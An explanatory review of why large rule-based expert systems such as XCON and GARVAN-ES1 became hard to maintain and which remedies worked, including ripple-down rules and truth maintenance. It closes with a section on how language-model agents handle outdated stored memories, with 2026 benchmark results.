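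Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) argue in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that implicit strategies of this kind make rules less predictable. In one of their examples, a program that displays car warnings has separate instructions for low tyre pressure and low brake fluid. If both are low and the program follows only one instruction, the driver gets one warning instead of two. Following a single instruction makes sense when the instructions are alternatives, but not when each adds something, and a reader can't tell from the instructions which is the case. Preece and colleagues describe a related problem in which rule bases that depend on the interpreter trying specific rules before general ones can go wrong if their owner moves them to an interpreter that uses a different order.

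Gaines and Compton write in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that although rules are modular, the consequences of changing them are not. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues go further in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, writing that new rules "invariably affected" a system's existing performance. That seems too strong, since McDermott's unplanned additions to R1 in 1980 hardly disturbed its existing rules. Those additions mostly covered new situations, though, so they had few older rules to compete with.

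### Rules with no recorded purpose

To change a rule safely, an engineer needs to know what it is for. According to Yen and colleagues, one of the main difficulties with XCON was that nobody had properly specified the functions of its rules, which made them hard to understand and modify. A rule's text gives its conditions and action, but not the reason for a condition or the other rules that the author had in mind.

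In the fan example, suppose the engineer repairs the new-cabinet rule by adding the condition that the current cabinet has a fan. Years later, a colleague reads the rule and can't tell whether the condition reflects a fact about the hardware or is left over from a discontinued product. If the colleague removes it to tidy up, the old fault returns.

According to Compton and colleagues, MYCIN's builders put the conditions within a rule in order of importance. The interpreter worked through them in that order, so the program considered the most significant data first and asked the doctor questions in a sensible sequence. The knowledge base did not record the purpose of this order. An engineer who assumed that order made no difference, as in ordinary logic, could have rearranged the conditions and disrupted the consultation without making any rule false. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert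 System*, Clancey found that much of the reasoning behind such rules was not stated in the rules.

Maintainers who cannot tell whether a rule still matters have good reason to leave it alone, so the rule base accumulates rules that nobody needs. When McDermott's team rewrote R1 in 1980, the person who had written most of the original rules was there to judge which ones could be removed, but Digital's later maintainers did not have that person's help.

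Ordinary programs had this problem too, perhaps more severely. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that R1 was the fourth attempt to automate the configuration of Digital's computers. They attribute the first three failures partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to understand how parts of the program interacted and to add new knowledge. Rules were an improvement, but they did not include the reasons behind them.

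### Knowledge taken out of context

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, interpreted thyroid blood tests and added comments to laboratory reports to help family doctors decide what to do next. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and its maintainers worked on it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Gaines and Compton report that it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year and grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. By then it was difficult to maintain, and its developers could add only about two rules a day.

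The work did improve the results. *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, a retrospective, cites a 1989 paper for an improvement from 96% to 99.7%, which appears to be GARVAN-ES1's accuracy. At 6,000 reports a year, that would cut the number of faulty reports from 240 to about 18. Like XCON, the system produced good output even though its rule base was hard to change.

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced the difficulty to how experts explain their decisions. In their view, experts always justify why a decision is correct rather than report how they reached it, and the justification varies with the situation in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and sufficient in that situation, but it causes problems when a knowledge engineer turns it into a rule that applies everywhere.

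Gaines and Compton include test results from three patients that show how this happens. All three patients had low T3 and FTI, which are measures of thyroid hormone.

- The first patient had a normal level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The correct diagnosis was number 32 on the system's list.
- The second had a high level of TSH, and the correct diagnosis was number 11.
- The third also had a high level of TSH, but the correct diagnosis was number 15.

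If an engineer asks why the second patient has a different diagnosis from the first, an expert can truthfully answer that the TSH is high, without mentioning the low T3 and FTI that both patients have. But a rule that gives diagnosis 11 to everyone with high TSH is wrong, because it also matches patients on antithyroid drugs with high TSH, high T3 and normal FTI, for whom the system's correct diagnosis is number 46. If the interpreter gives priority to more specialised rules, the longer rule for diagnosis 46 will override the faulty one and hide the mistake until a patient with high TSH satisfies no more specialised rule.

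Adding the missing context isn't enough, because the third patient has the same three readings as the second. The expert told them apart by the record, which listed the third patient as ill and the second as not. Nobody had needed to mention illness until a case depended on it. McDermott had noticed much the same thing with R1's experts. Compton and Jansen responded with ripple-down rules, which keep each correction in the context where the expert made it.

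One system is limited evidence for the sweeping claim that experts "never" report their reasoning, and the claim fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. The hardware determines how many slave tape drives a master can serve, regardless of who states the number or why. Medical diagnosis depends more on judgement, so an expert's justification is more likely to omit something important.

### Brittleness

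Rule bases could also fail without being edited. A brittle system performs well on the cases its builders foresaw but fails suddenly and badly on cases slightly outside them. Compton, Preston and colleagues compare such a system with a trainee in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. The system may do better on ordinary cases, but a trainee can notice that a case is too difficult and ask for help.

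Their example, which they suspect is apocryphal, is a program that concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant, because nobody has given it the information that only women become pregnant. ONCOCIN's rule checker made a similar but harmless mistake, this one documented, when it reported a missing rule for a combination of values that had no medical meaning. When the team discussed this, they realised that several yes-or-no quantities were really alternative values of a single quantity. The experts had always known that only one of these values could be true at a time, but nobody had recorded this in the program. With three such quantities, exactly one of which can be true, five of the eight possible combinations are meaningless.

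A more consequential example is that R1 drew the complete machine even for plants that could build only part of it. R1 had no information about what a plant would do with the diagram, so it couldn't detect that its usual output was unhelpful.

Large rule bases were brittle for two reasons. First, they lacked background knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues note that MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases, but MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. It therefore couldn't fall back on physiology, as a doctor can, when faced with an odd combination of findings. Second, the rules didn't record where they stopped being reliable. A rule ran whenever its conditions held, even if the case was unlike the ones its author had in mind.

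Writing a rule for every possible case is unrealistic. The Garvan data describe each patient by 32 attributes. Even if each attribute had only two values, there would be more than four billion combinations, and Compton and colleagues had 21,822 cases. Most combinations may never occur, and experts' answers about patterns they haven't seen are speculative.

Compton and colleagues tried to make a program warn its users when a case was unusual. For each path through the rules, the program recorded the values that had appeared in earlier cases. If a new case followed the same path but had a value outside that record, the program flagged its conclusion for an expert to check. For example, if every earlier patient on the path to "pregnant" had been a woman, a man on that path would trigger a warning.

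In a first test, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The program warned about every error it made, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger tests, with a program standing in for the expert, the warnings caught many but not all errors. One weakness is that the method checks each attribute separately. Suppose a hormone level is normal in children but alarming in adults, and both children and adults have already followed the same path through the rules. An adult with that level then triggers no warning, because the age and the hormone level have each appeared on that path before.

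### Size, change and the way people gathered the knowledge

Large rule bases were usually old and covered a changing subject, so it is hard to separate the causes of their failures. The causes are easier to separate in smaller medical systems such as ONCOCIN, which had conflicts and gaps while its developers were still building it. Years of growth or changes in the world cannot have caused these problems, which came from the specialist's omissions and from mistakes in entering the rules. Bench-Capon, Coenen and colleagues likewise found, in *Two Aspects of the Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, that people often built a knowledge base after studying the subject too superficially to capture its real structure.

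GARVAN-ES1 dealt with human physiology, which is far more stable than Digital's product range, but it still needed constant correction. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites Compton's experience of a system that always needed one more essential change as evidence that a knowledge base may never be finished, even if its subject stops changing. However, Compton and colleagues took their 21,822 cases from a period when the pattern of test results did not appear to be changing, which suggests that it did change at other times.

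The difficulty of maintaining a rule base depends more on how many rules can affect one another than on the total number of rules. GARVAN-ES1 was hard to maintain at 650 rules, while R1 was still easy to extend at 850. One likely reason is that GARVAN-ES1's rules all drew on the same set of test results, so a new rule could compete with many others. R1 split its work into subtasks, so only a few rules competed at any step.

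Bobrow and colleagues give a breakdown of about 2,500 rules that Digital and Carnegie Mellon added to R1. Just under 40% were major refinements of its knowledge, and another 10% made minor improvements to its output. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended R1 to tasks such as laying out cables. Nearly half of the added rules therefore improved how R1 did its original job, which suggests gaps in the knowledge that people first gathered. These figures leave out part of the effect of changing products, because a new product often required an engineer to edit an old rule rather than write a new one.

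Each cause made the others worse. When Digital released a new cabinet, its engineers had to guess why existing rules excluded certain cabinets and work out which other rules would stop running if they changed those rules.

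## Which ways of maintaining rule bases worked?

Ripple-down rules have the best record. In this method nobody edits an old rule, and each correction becomes an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer. Pathologists have used it to add thousands of rules to systems in daily use. For XCON, Digital tried a language that made the order of the program's steps explicit. Other researchers wrote programs that track which conclusions depend on which premises, and the Cyc project divided its knowledge into contexts that may contradict each other. All of these methods addressed real causes of trouble, but only ripple-down rules have much evidence from years of maintenance.

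### Making control explicit

By 1987 Digital was rewriting XCON in RIME, a new rule language whose name stood for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". In the old program, the order of events often depended on conflict resolution, so engineers had to control it indirectly, through the conditions of the rules. *The Taming of R1*, a 1986 article by van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott, describes an alternative in which each rule has a stated role in a standard sequence. Some rules propose next steps and others eliminate the unsuitable ones. The program then selects a step, carries it out and checks whether it has reached its goal.

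This could have prevented the missing fan in the earlier example, where a new rule moved the program on to a second cabinet before an older rule could add a fan to the first. If "finish the current cabinet" were a declared step with its own rules, the program would complete it before any rule could propose a new cabinet. The engineer who wrote the new-cabinet rule wouldn't need to know that the fan rule existed.

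Bachant (1988) presents the RIME language as a programming methodology and as groundwork for a future tool that would collect knowledge for XCON. Although XCON had thousands of rules and had been used successfully for years, she writes that Digital understood its task well enough to run the program every day but not well enough to design such a tool.

Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while Digital was still writing the new XCON, so they could judge only its potential. At that stage, evaluators could check whether a rule's form made its purpose clear and whether an engineer could tell where a new rule belonged, but not how the rule base would look after several years in which half the rules changed annually. It would have been hard to credit even a later improvement to RIME alone, because any rewrite removes clutter, as McDermott's rewrite of R1 did in 1980. Bachant was also one of the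 three evaluators, so the assessment was not independent.

XCON's rule base remained large. *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z* gives XCON 17,000 rules and 31,000 components in 1989, well above the 10,129 rules reported for September 1988. The 17,000 figure may include Digital's related configuration programs.

Yen and colleagues built a different system, CLASP, whose workings show more exactly what explicit control involves. The action of a CLASP rule is always a named operation, such as displaying a car's status. Separate "methods" set out how to perform the operation in different situations, and each operation has a list of filters that determine which of the applicable methods run. In their car example, the warnings for low tyre pressure and low brake fluid are separate methods, so the filters determine what appears when a car has both faults:

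- By default, CLASP first removes any method that the programmer has marked as less preferable than another candidate. It then removes any method with a more specific rival, and finally keeps only the most recently written of those that remain. Neither warning is more specific than the other, so the driver sees only the newer one.
- If the programmer lists "most specific" followed by "select all", both methods survive and the driver sees both warnings.

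If someone later adds a special warning for low tyre pressure on a moving car, then with the second list of filters the new warning will replace the general tyre warning and leave the brake warning alone. An engineer can predict this from the definition of the operation. Under the default filters, however, the driver still misses a warning, so explicit control helps only if programmers think about which filters they want. The evidence for CLASP is an implemented system and a simple worked example, with no record of maintenance.

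*A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* attributes all the main difficulties of large rule-based programs to control: rules that apply when they shouldn't, rules that run in the wrong order, and behaviour that is hard to change. Control can't be the whole explanation, because ONCOCIN's checker also found missing rules, which can't be fixed by reordering the existing ones.

Configuration researchers increasingly moved away from rules. *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z* attributes this partly to the poor modularity of systems like XCON, in a field where up to a third of a parts catalogue may change in a year. Many researchers turned to constraints, which are statements that any acceptable answer must satisfy, such as "every full cabinet has a fan." A separate program searches for an arrangement that satisfies all the constraints, and the fan requirement holds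 whatever order the program fills the cabinets in. Constraints still go out of date when the hardware changes, but a maintainer has fewer interactions to trace.

### Correcting a rule with an exception

RIME let engineers change any rule and was meant to make the consequences easier to see. Compton and colleagues observe that the languages of the early expert systems, including OPS5, gave developers great flexibility in organising their knowledge, and that the resulting programs were as hard to maintain as any other software. Ripple-down rules give developers less freedom, because the program places each new rule and the rule's position limits which cases it can affect.

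An expert runs the system on real cases as they arrive. If an answer is wrong, the expert gives the right one and selects features of the case that justify it. The program turns these into a rule and stores the case with it. Compton and Jansen used the term "cornerstone cases" for these stored cases, each of which has required a change in the system's knowledge.

Richards illustrates the method with a system that identifies animals. The system starts with one default rule, rule 0, which always applies and doesn't identify any animal.

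1. A frog arrives. It croaks and reproduces in water. Rule 0 gives no answer, so the expert enters "frog" and selects the croaking as the reason. Rule 1 becomes: if it croaks, it is a frog. The program stores this frog as the rule's cornerstone case.
2. A leopard arrives. It growls, has black spots and suckles its young. Rule 1 fails, so the system again has no answer. The expert adds rule 2: if it has black spots, it is a leopard. The program will try rule 2 only when rule 1 has failed.
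3. A toad arrives. It croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and reproduces in water. Rule 1 applies, so the system answers "frog" without trying rule 2. The expert enters "toad", and the program compares the toad with the stored frog. The toad has short back legs and black spots, and the frog's record has neither. The expert selects the short legs, and the program attaches rule 3 to rule 1 as an exception: if it also has short back legs, it is a toad.

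Two more animals complete the example. A tiger fails rules 1 and 2, so the expert adds rule 4, for stripes, which the program tries after rule 2. A panther with black spots on a black coat satisfies rule 2, and the system calls it a leopard. The expert adds an exception for black animals, rule 5. The finished structure looks like this:

- Rule 0: always → no identification
  - Rule 1: croaks → frog
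    - Exception, rule 3: short back legs → toad
  - If rule 1 fails, rule 2: black spots → leopard
    - Exception, rule 5: black coat → panther
  - If rule 2 also fails, rule 4: stripes → tiger

The last rule to succeed on a case's path gives the answer. Each rule also inherits the conditions on the path leading to it. For Rule 5, the expert had to state only that the animal has a black coat, but the rule applies only to animals that also have black spots and do not croak.

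The toad correction cannot affect leopards, because an animal reaches rule 3 only by satisfying rule 1. More generally, when an expert attaches an exception to a rule, it can change the answers only for cases that got their answer from that rule and that satisfy the exception's condition. The expert must choose a condition that the rule's cornerstone case fails, so that case keeps its answer. Gaines and Compton likewise state that a new rule can affect only cases that would otherwise have fallen under one particular earlier rule.

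This guarantee covers every case that got its answer from another rule, but among cases answered by the corrected rule, it covers only those the system has stored. Suppose the system correctly identified a short-legged frog last month and didn't store the case because it had made no mistake. Once rule 3 exists, the system will call the same animal a toad until someone notices and adds an exception to rule 3.

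A version of the thyroid system GARVAN-ES1 rebuilt with ripple-down rules shows how exceptions preserve context in practice. Its rule for diagnosis 11 required high TSH and was an exception to a more general rule for low T3 and FTI. The diagnosis 11 rule gave the wrong answer for an ill patient who needed diagnosis 15. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences between this patient and the stored one: the new patient was ill, was not marked as ovulatory, and had a "high" entry in an additional field for borderline TSH. The expert could have required all three, which would have made a very narrow rule, but chose illness alone. The new rule needed no hormone conditions of its own because, as an exception to the diagnosis 11 rule, it applied only to patients who already met them.

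Gaines and Compton also explain why editing the faulty rule would be riskier. If an engineer narrows the rule for diagnosis 11, some patients who used to satisfy it will fall back to the more general rule above it. The engineer then has to consider the cases under both rules, which makes mistakes more likely.

### Ripple-down rules in use

Researchers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, replacing about 650 complicated rules with about 550 simpler ones. Gaines and Compton report that the rate of adding rules rose from two a day to ten an hour. That is a fortyfold increase, assuming an eight-hour day. The work probably went faster partly because the researchers already knew the subject, cases and correct answers well.

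PEIRS, a system that added comments to chemical pathology reports, is a better test because it grew while a hospital was using it. Kang, Preston and Compton report in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that it went into routine use with about 200 rules and grew to about 1,800. An expert added all of these rules without help from a knowledge engineer or programmer, who was needed only to set up the initial description of the data. GARVAN-ES1, which covered a closely related subject, had become hard to extend with little more than a third as many rules.

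The largest record comes from *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules*, a 2006 paper by Compton, Peters, Edwards and Lavers. Over 29 months at one pathology laboratory, experts added more than 16,000 rules and the software interpreted 6 million cases. That is about 550 new rules a month, or one for every 375 cases. The laboratory added about twice as many rules a year as XCON's maintainers changed, but an exception with one or two conditions takes much less work than one of XCON's long rules.

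These figures show that experts could keep correcting the knowledge at a high rate and thought it worth doing, but not how many of the 6 million interpretations were right. The method's developers reported the figures, which come from a laboratory where the method had succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often other organisations tried it and gave up.

Kang and colleagues tested an extended version of the method, which can give several answers for one case. In this version, many stored cases may reach a new rule, and the rule has to exclude all those for which its answer would be wrong. The program shows the expert how the new case differs from one stored case, and the expert picks a condition. The program discards the stored cases that condition excludes, then repeats the process with one that remains. In the animal example, an expert might add a separate rule for the toad that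 has to exclude both the frog and the leopard. Croaking excludes the leopard and black spots exclude the frog, so a rule that requires both features applies only to the toad.

To see whether this would demand too much of experts, the researchers replaced the human expert with a program that had learned rules from the full set of cases. They used three collections of cases (chess, noughts and crosses, and thyroid diagnosis), each in nine random orders. The system learned from up to 75% of the cases and was tested on the remaining 25%. The researchers also varied the simulated expert's level of expertise, from using all the relevant conditions to picking differences at random.

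The systems built with some expertise made about as many errors as one that a machine-learning program had built from all the training cases, but those built by random choice did not do as well. So when a condition separates two stored cases, someone still has to judge whether the difference matters. An expert who distinguished the ill thyroid patient by an irrelevant field would pass the program's check, and the mistake would appear only with later patients.

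### The costs of never editing

The original version often requires repetition. Suppose that after building the five-rule animal system, the expert also wants it to report whether each animal is an amphibian or a mammal. The original version allows only one answer for each case, so every rule needs an exception with a combined answer such as "frog, amphibian". Richards counts ten rules for this, compared with eight in the newer version, which allows several answers. But if the expert had wanted combined answers from the start, the original version would have needed five rules and the newer one six.

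Old mistakes also stay in the structure. In the version that can give several answers, the program also applies the leopard rule to the toad, because the toad has black spots. The expert can stop this by adding an exception for short back legs. The system then effectively defines a leopard as an animal that has black spots and does not have short back legs. This definition gives the right answers for the animals the system has seen, but no zoologist would write it. In the pure form of the method, nobody can give the leopard rule a better condition later.

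This may not matter much for a pathology laboratory, since users need a correct comment and rarely read the whole rule base. It would matter more to someone who wanted to learn the subject from the rules or check them for bad policy. Discontinued products would also be a problem. Digital could have kept adding exceptions for each new cabinet, but the system would still have had to go through the rules for discontinued cabinets to reach those exceptions.

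Finally, ripple-down rules depend on an expert who reviews the answers. According to Richards, experts at the Garvan Institute normally looked at a case, made a recommendation and, if asked, pointed to the features that supported it. Correcting the system added little to that work. If nobody reviews the output, errors go uncorrected. A hospital alert that fails to appear would go unnoticed under ripple-down rules, as it does under ordinary rules.

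### Recording what each conclusion rests on

An exception corrects one answer but not the other conclusions that rest on the same mistaken fact. Jon Doyle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addressed that problem in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). His program works alongside a reasoning program and records why that program accepts each statement. When a statement loses its support, the conclusions that depended on it also lose their support.

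In an invented example, a computer order form lists the customer's site as having three-phase power, which some large equipment requires. The program draws several conclusions, and then the customer reports that the form was wrong.

| Statement | Recorded reason | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| A. The site has three-phase power | Premise, from the order form | Withdrawn |
| B. The large cabinet is suitable | A | Withdrawn |
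| C. The order includes eight disk drives | Premise, from the order form | Kept |
| D. All the drives will fit in one cabinet | B and C | Withdrawn |
| E. The order needs eight drive cables | C | Kept |

Withdrawing premise A removes two conclusions, B and D, even though D doesn't mention power. E stays because it doesn't depend on A. If the program had a second, independent reason for D, D would stay too.

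Doyle's system labels each statement "in" or "out". A reason consists of two lists, I and O, and the labelling follows this rule:

A statement is in if, for at least one of its reasons, every statement in I is in and every statement in O is out.

The second list lets a program record an assumption. For example, it might assume that a customer wants standard cables unless the order specifies others. The reason for "use standard cables" then has "the order specifies other cables" in its O list. The program stops using the assumption as soon as it accepts that statement.

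The system keeps statements after they go out. If the customer rings back to confirm that the site does have three-phase power, A comes back in, and so do B and D, without the system repeating any reasoning. The system also does not allow circular support. If X and Y are each the only reason for the other, both are out. When the system detects a contradiction, it traces the reasons back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of those assumptions.

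All this depends on recording a reason for every conclusion. If the reasoning program had stored D without noting that it depended on B, D would have remained after the correction. A premise doesn't depend on anything else in the system, so it stays until someone withdraws it. The system can identify which conclusions to withdraw if the order form is wrong, but it cannot detect that the form is wrong.

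Truth maintenance could have done only a limited amount for a rule base like XCON's, because it handles conclusions that a program draws about a case, and the program treats a rule that an engineer typed in as a premise. For example, one XCON rule excluded a particular cabinet. A program could have flagged that exclusion when the reason for it disappeared, but only if somebody had recorded the reason.

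In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches et al. (1985) attribute both poor explanations and maintenance problems to developers' failure to explicitly represent the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design. They propose putting this knowledge into the knowledge base, where a program can use it to explain answers and keep the system consistent. But whoever writes the rules must justify each condition at the time, when the reason seems obvious, and the justifications help somebody else years later. Busy engineers are therefore likely to leave them out.

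### Letting contexts disagree

Doyle's system removes a contradiction by giving up one of the assumptions behind it. Sometimes nobody knows which to give up, and it may be better to keep the conflicting assumptions and reason from each separately. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (1986) made this practical by recording which sets of assumptions support each conclusion.

Menzies describes HT4, a program inspired by de Kleer's. In his example, two economists contribute to one theory. Dr Thick believes that rising foreign sales increase company profits, while Dr Thin believes they reduce profits. HT4 has to explain why investor confidence and wage restraint rose and inflation fell, given that foreign sales rose and domestic sales fell.

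HT4 finds every chain of causes that links the known inputs to the observations. Some chains depend on profits rising and others on profits falling, so the program sorts them into two internally consistent "worlds". The world in which profits rise explains all three observations, and the world in which they fall explains two. The two economists' views can therefore stay in the same knowledge base, and the data give some reason to prefer one.

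Menzies reports that HT4 and a predecessor, QMOD, found previously unnoticed errors in published theories about how nerves and glands interact. They found these errors using the data that the original researchers had published to support the theories. Because these were checks of scientific theories, they don't show how a working rule base would fare over years of changes.

Cyc applied the idea of separate contexts on a far larger scale. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to give computers the common-sense knowledge that expert systems lacked. Programmed with what every adult knows about bodies, objects and time, MYCIN's successors might make less absurd mistakes on unfamiliar cases. The project's staff entered this knowledge by hand and found that they could not keep so many statements consistent.

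Cyc's developers divided its knowledge base into microtheories, which are groups of statements that share a set of assumptions, such as a period of history, a work of fiction or a level of scientific detail. Statements within one microtheory should be consistent, but they may contradict those in another. For example, one microtheory can include the statement that vampires don't exist, while another, about the novel *Dracula*, includes the statement that Count Dracula is a vampire. A microtheory can also inherit statements from a more general one, so the staff don't have to re-enter basic facts about people and places for each novel.

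Someone who edits Cyc's *Dracula* microtheory only has to check the change against that microtheory and those it inherits from. The difficulty is then choosing the right microtheory for each statement. A statement in too narrow a microtheory won't be available where it is needed, and one in too broad a microtheory will apply where it is false. ONCOCIN's developers had made the same kind of mistake on a much smaller scale.

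Lenat reported in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995) that after about a decade and a person-century of work, Cyc had roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-entered statements about them. That averages 10,000 statements per person-year, or about 40 each working day. Most of the effort went into writing down knowledge about the concepts, so the figures reveal little about how much work it took to keep that knowledge correct. They do show that a large team could keep adding to a knowledge base of a million statements without making all of it consistent. Being able to store contradictory statements doesn't show that Cyc had common sense.

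### What the successful repairs have in common

Where these methods helped, they limited how much of the rule base a change could affect. An exception affects only the cases under one rule, and a change to a microtheory affects only that context and any that inherit from it. RIME aimed for something similar by giving each rule a defined role. Keeping changes local matters most when the original authors have left. Lindenmayer and colleagues note that the original developer of the Hubble telescope's planning system no longer ran it or maintained its rules, which made its qualities as software more important.

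These methods also kept some record of why each piece of knowledge was there. Truth maintenance does this most thoroughly, by listing the support for each conclusion. Ripple-down rules store a cornerstone case with each rule, which takes no extra effort. The case shows a later expert which patient made the rule necessary, though it doesn't explain the medical reasoning behind the rule.

Tests against past cases are the third common element, though only some of the methods use them. Compton and Jansen's system rechecked its cornerstone cases after every change, and HT4 compared theories with published observations. Ripple-down rules combine all three elements and have the longest record of successful maintenance. The combination probably helped, but so did the nature of the task, because pathologists were already reading the reports and a wrong comment on one report did not alter the next.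 In XCON, by contrast, an early decision about a cabinet could affect everything placed after it.

Past cases are also a poor guide when the right answer has changed. Suppose a laboratory adopts a new guideline, and a patient whose results are identical to those in a stored case should now get a different comment. No existing feature separates the two cases, so the expert cannot write a valid exception. Gaines and Compton allow the expert to add a new attribute, and the date of the test would work here. Otherwise somebody has to retire the old case, so the stored cases need maintenance too (Menzies calls the general difficulty the recursive maintenance problem). Digital would have faced this constantly, because a configuration that was correct one year could include a part it no longer sold the next.

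## Can agents tell when a stored memory is out of date?

Agents usually cope when a user states a change outright and the memory software links the new entry to the old one. They do much worse when the user only implies the change, and worse still when a change in one fact undermines others. On STALE, a benchmark released in May 2026, the best model in the original tests answered 55% of questions correctly. Systems with an extra step that looks for outdated assumptions have since scored around 70%. It is still unclear whether an agent can work out from ordinary conversation which of its memory entries depend on others.

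### Why a relevant memory can be wrong

Many agents retrieve the entries closest in meaning to the current request, and an entry stays just as close after it becomes false. If a user who has moved asks for the best route to work, an old note about the commute matches as well as it did on the day the agent wrote it. It may match better than a later remark about signing a new lease, even though that remark made the note obsolete.

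*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory retrieval with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, the store might contain both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and the question would be which team the cyclist rides for now. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 test questions. Picking a version at random would give roughly the same result, since most facts had two versions.

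The software also records when each statement became true. When Murshed took the two best matches and put the newer one first, the current version came first for 92.5% of questions. But the answering model was still given the old version too. With this ordering, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%, while GLM-4.6's rose slightly. Once Murshed displayed the year beside each statement, both models answered about 95% of questions correctly, so there is a simple remedy when the versions of a single fact are clearly dated.

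Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found the same weakness on different data. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated to the question. When the researchers replaced one of these with the outdated version of the answer, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3 14B's to 87.8%. Both models are small, and the test was harder than most real updates because its "current" facts were often false. One named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' training favoured the outdated answer.

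Even a small share of stale entries can reach many tasks. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of an agent's entries are stale and that it retrieves ten for each task, independently of one another. The chance that all ten are current is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one stale entry is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Stale entries cluster around whatever has changed, so real retrieval isn't independent. After a user moves house, a question about restaurants may bring up several stale entries, while a question about programming may bring up none. Staleness therefore affects fewer tasks than the formula suggests, but those tasks get several wrong entries that are consistent with each other.

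### Explicit, implicit and cascading changes

Suppose an assistant has stored four entries about a user:

- Home: lives in Seattle.
- Commute: cycles to the office in 20 minutes.
- Gym: uses a gym on the cycle route home.
- Classes: prefers evening exercise classes.

The user then moves to Portland. If they say "I've moved from Seattle to Portland", this is an explicit replacement, and the assistant only has to recognise that the statement and the home entry are both about where the user lives.

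The user might instead ask how to set up electricity in a new flat in Portland, without mentioning Seattle. This is an implicit conflict, in which new evidence undermines an entry without referring to it. The assistant has to infer that people generally live where they set up electricity.

However the assistant learns of the move, the commute and gym entries become doubtful too. This is cascading invalidation, in which entries that depended on the old fact fail along with it. Neither entry mentions Seattle, and the user has said nothing about cycling or exercise. The preference for evening classes still holds, even though it is closer in meaning to the gym entry than the home entry is, so similarity is a poor guide to which entries a change affects.

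Keeping only the latest value of each attribute works well when new information explicitly replaces old. In a test of single-fact updates, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for this rule, the same as for a more elaborate system that revokes old memories, and 58.3% for keeping every version. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested the rule on invented messages about matters such as meeting times. When each message carried a correct label for the attribute it updated, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% of prompts without the labels.

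Assigning those labels is harder than applying the rule. Deng and Sinchaisri had four language models do it, and each recognised at least 98% of the messages that needed a label. But only 56–64% of the resulting prompts contained the right value and no wrong ones. A hand-written program recognised 81% of the messages, yet 78% of its prompts met that standard. The program never chose a wrong label, while the models sometimes labelled a message with the right person but the wrong attribute, so the new value replaced a fact that was still true.

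The messages in that test concerned a short, fixed list of attributes. When the models had to invent the labels themselves, on 32 questions from a public collection of long chats, they gave the old and new statements the same label at most twice. These models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

### The STALE benchmark

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built their benchmark entirely from implicit conflicts. Their definition has two conditions. The first is:

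mₙ ⊨ₖ ¬vₒ(a)

This means that the new message mₙ and general knowledge K together imply that attribute a no longer has its old value vₒ(a). The second condition is that no message marks the change explicitly, with a phrase such as "I no longer" or "actually, I now".

The benchmark has 400 scenarios. In Type I, the old and new messages concern the same attribute, as with Seattle and the Portland electricity. In Type II, a change to one attribute invalidates a belief about another, as when a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. A language model wrote the pairs of messages, a second check rejected conflicts that were too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. The researchers then expanded each message into a conversation and placed both conversations in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), most of it unrelated.

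Each scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in total. For the move to Portland, they might be:

- State resolution: "Does the user still live in Seattle?" The model should recognise that this is no longer so.
- Premise resistance: "Since the user lives in Seattle, can you plan a route to the office?" The model should reject the assumption.
- Implicit policy adaptation: "Can you suggest something for me to do this weekend?" The question names neither city, and the model should suggest something in Portland.

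A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Type I before the slash and Type II after it. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the benchmark's code repository, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*, and is not in the paper.

| Model or memory system | Recognises the change | Rejects the premise | Acts on the update | Overall |
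|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
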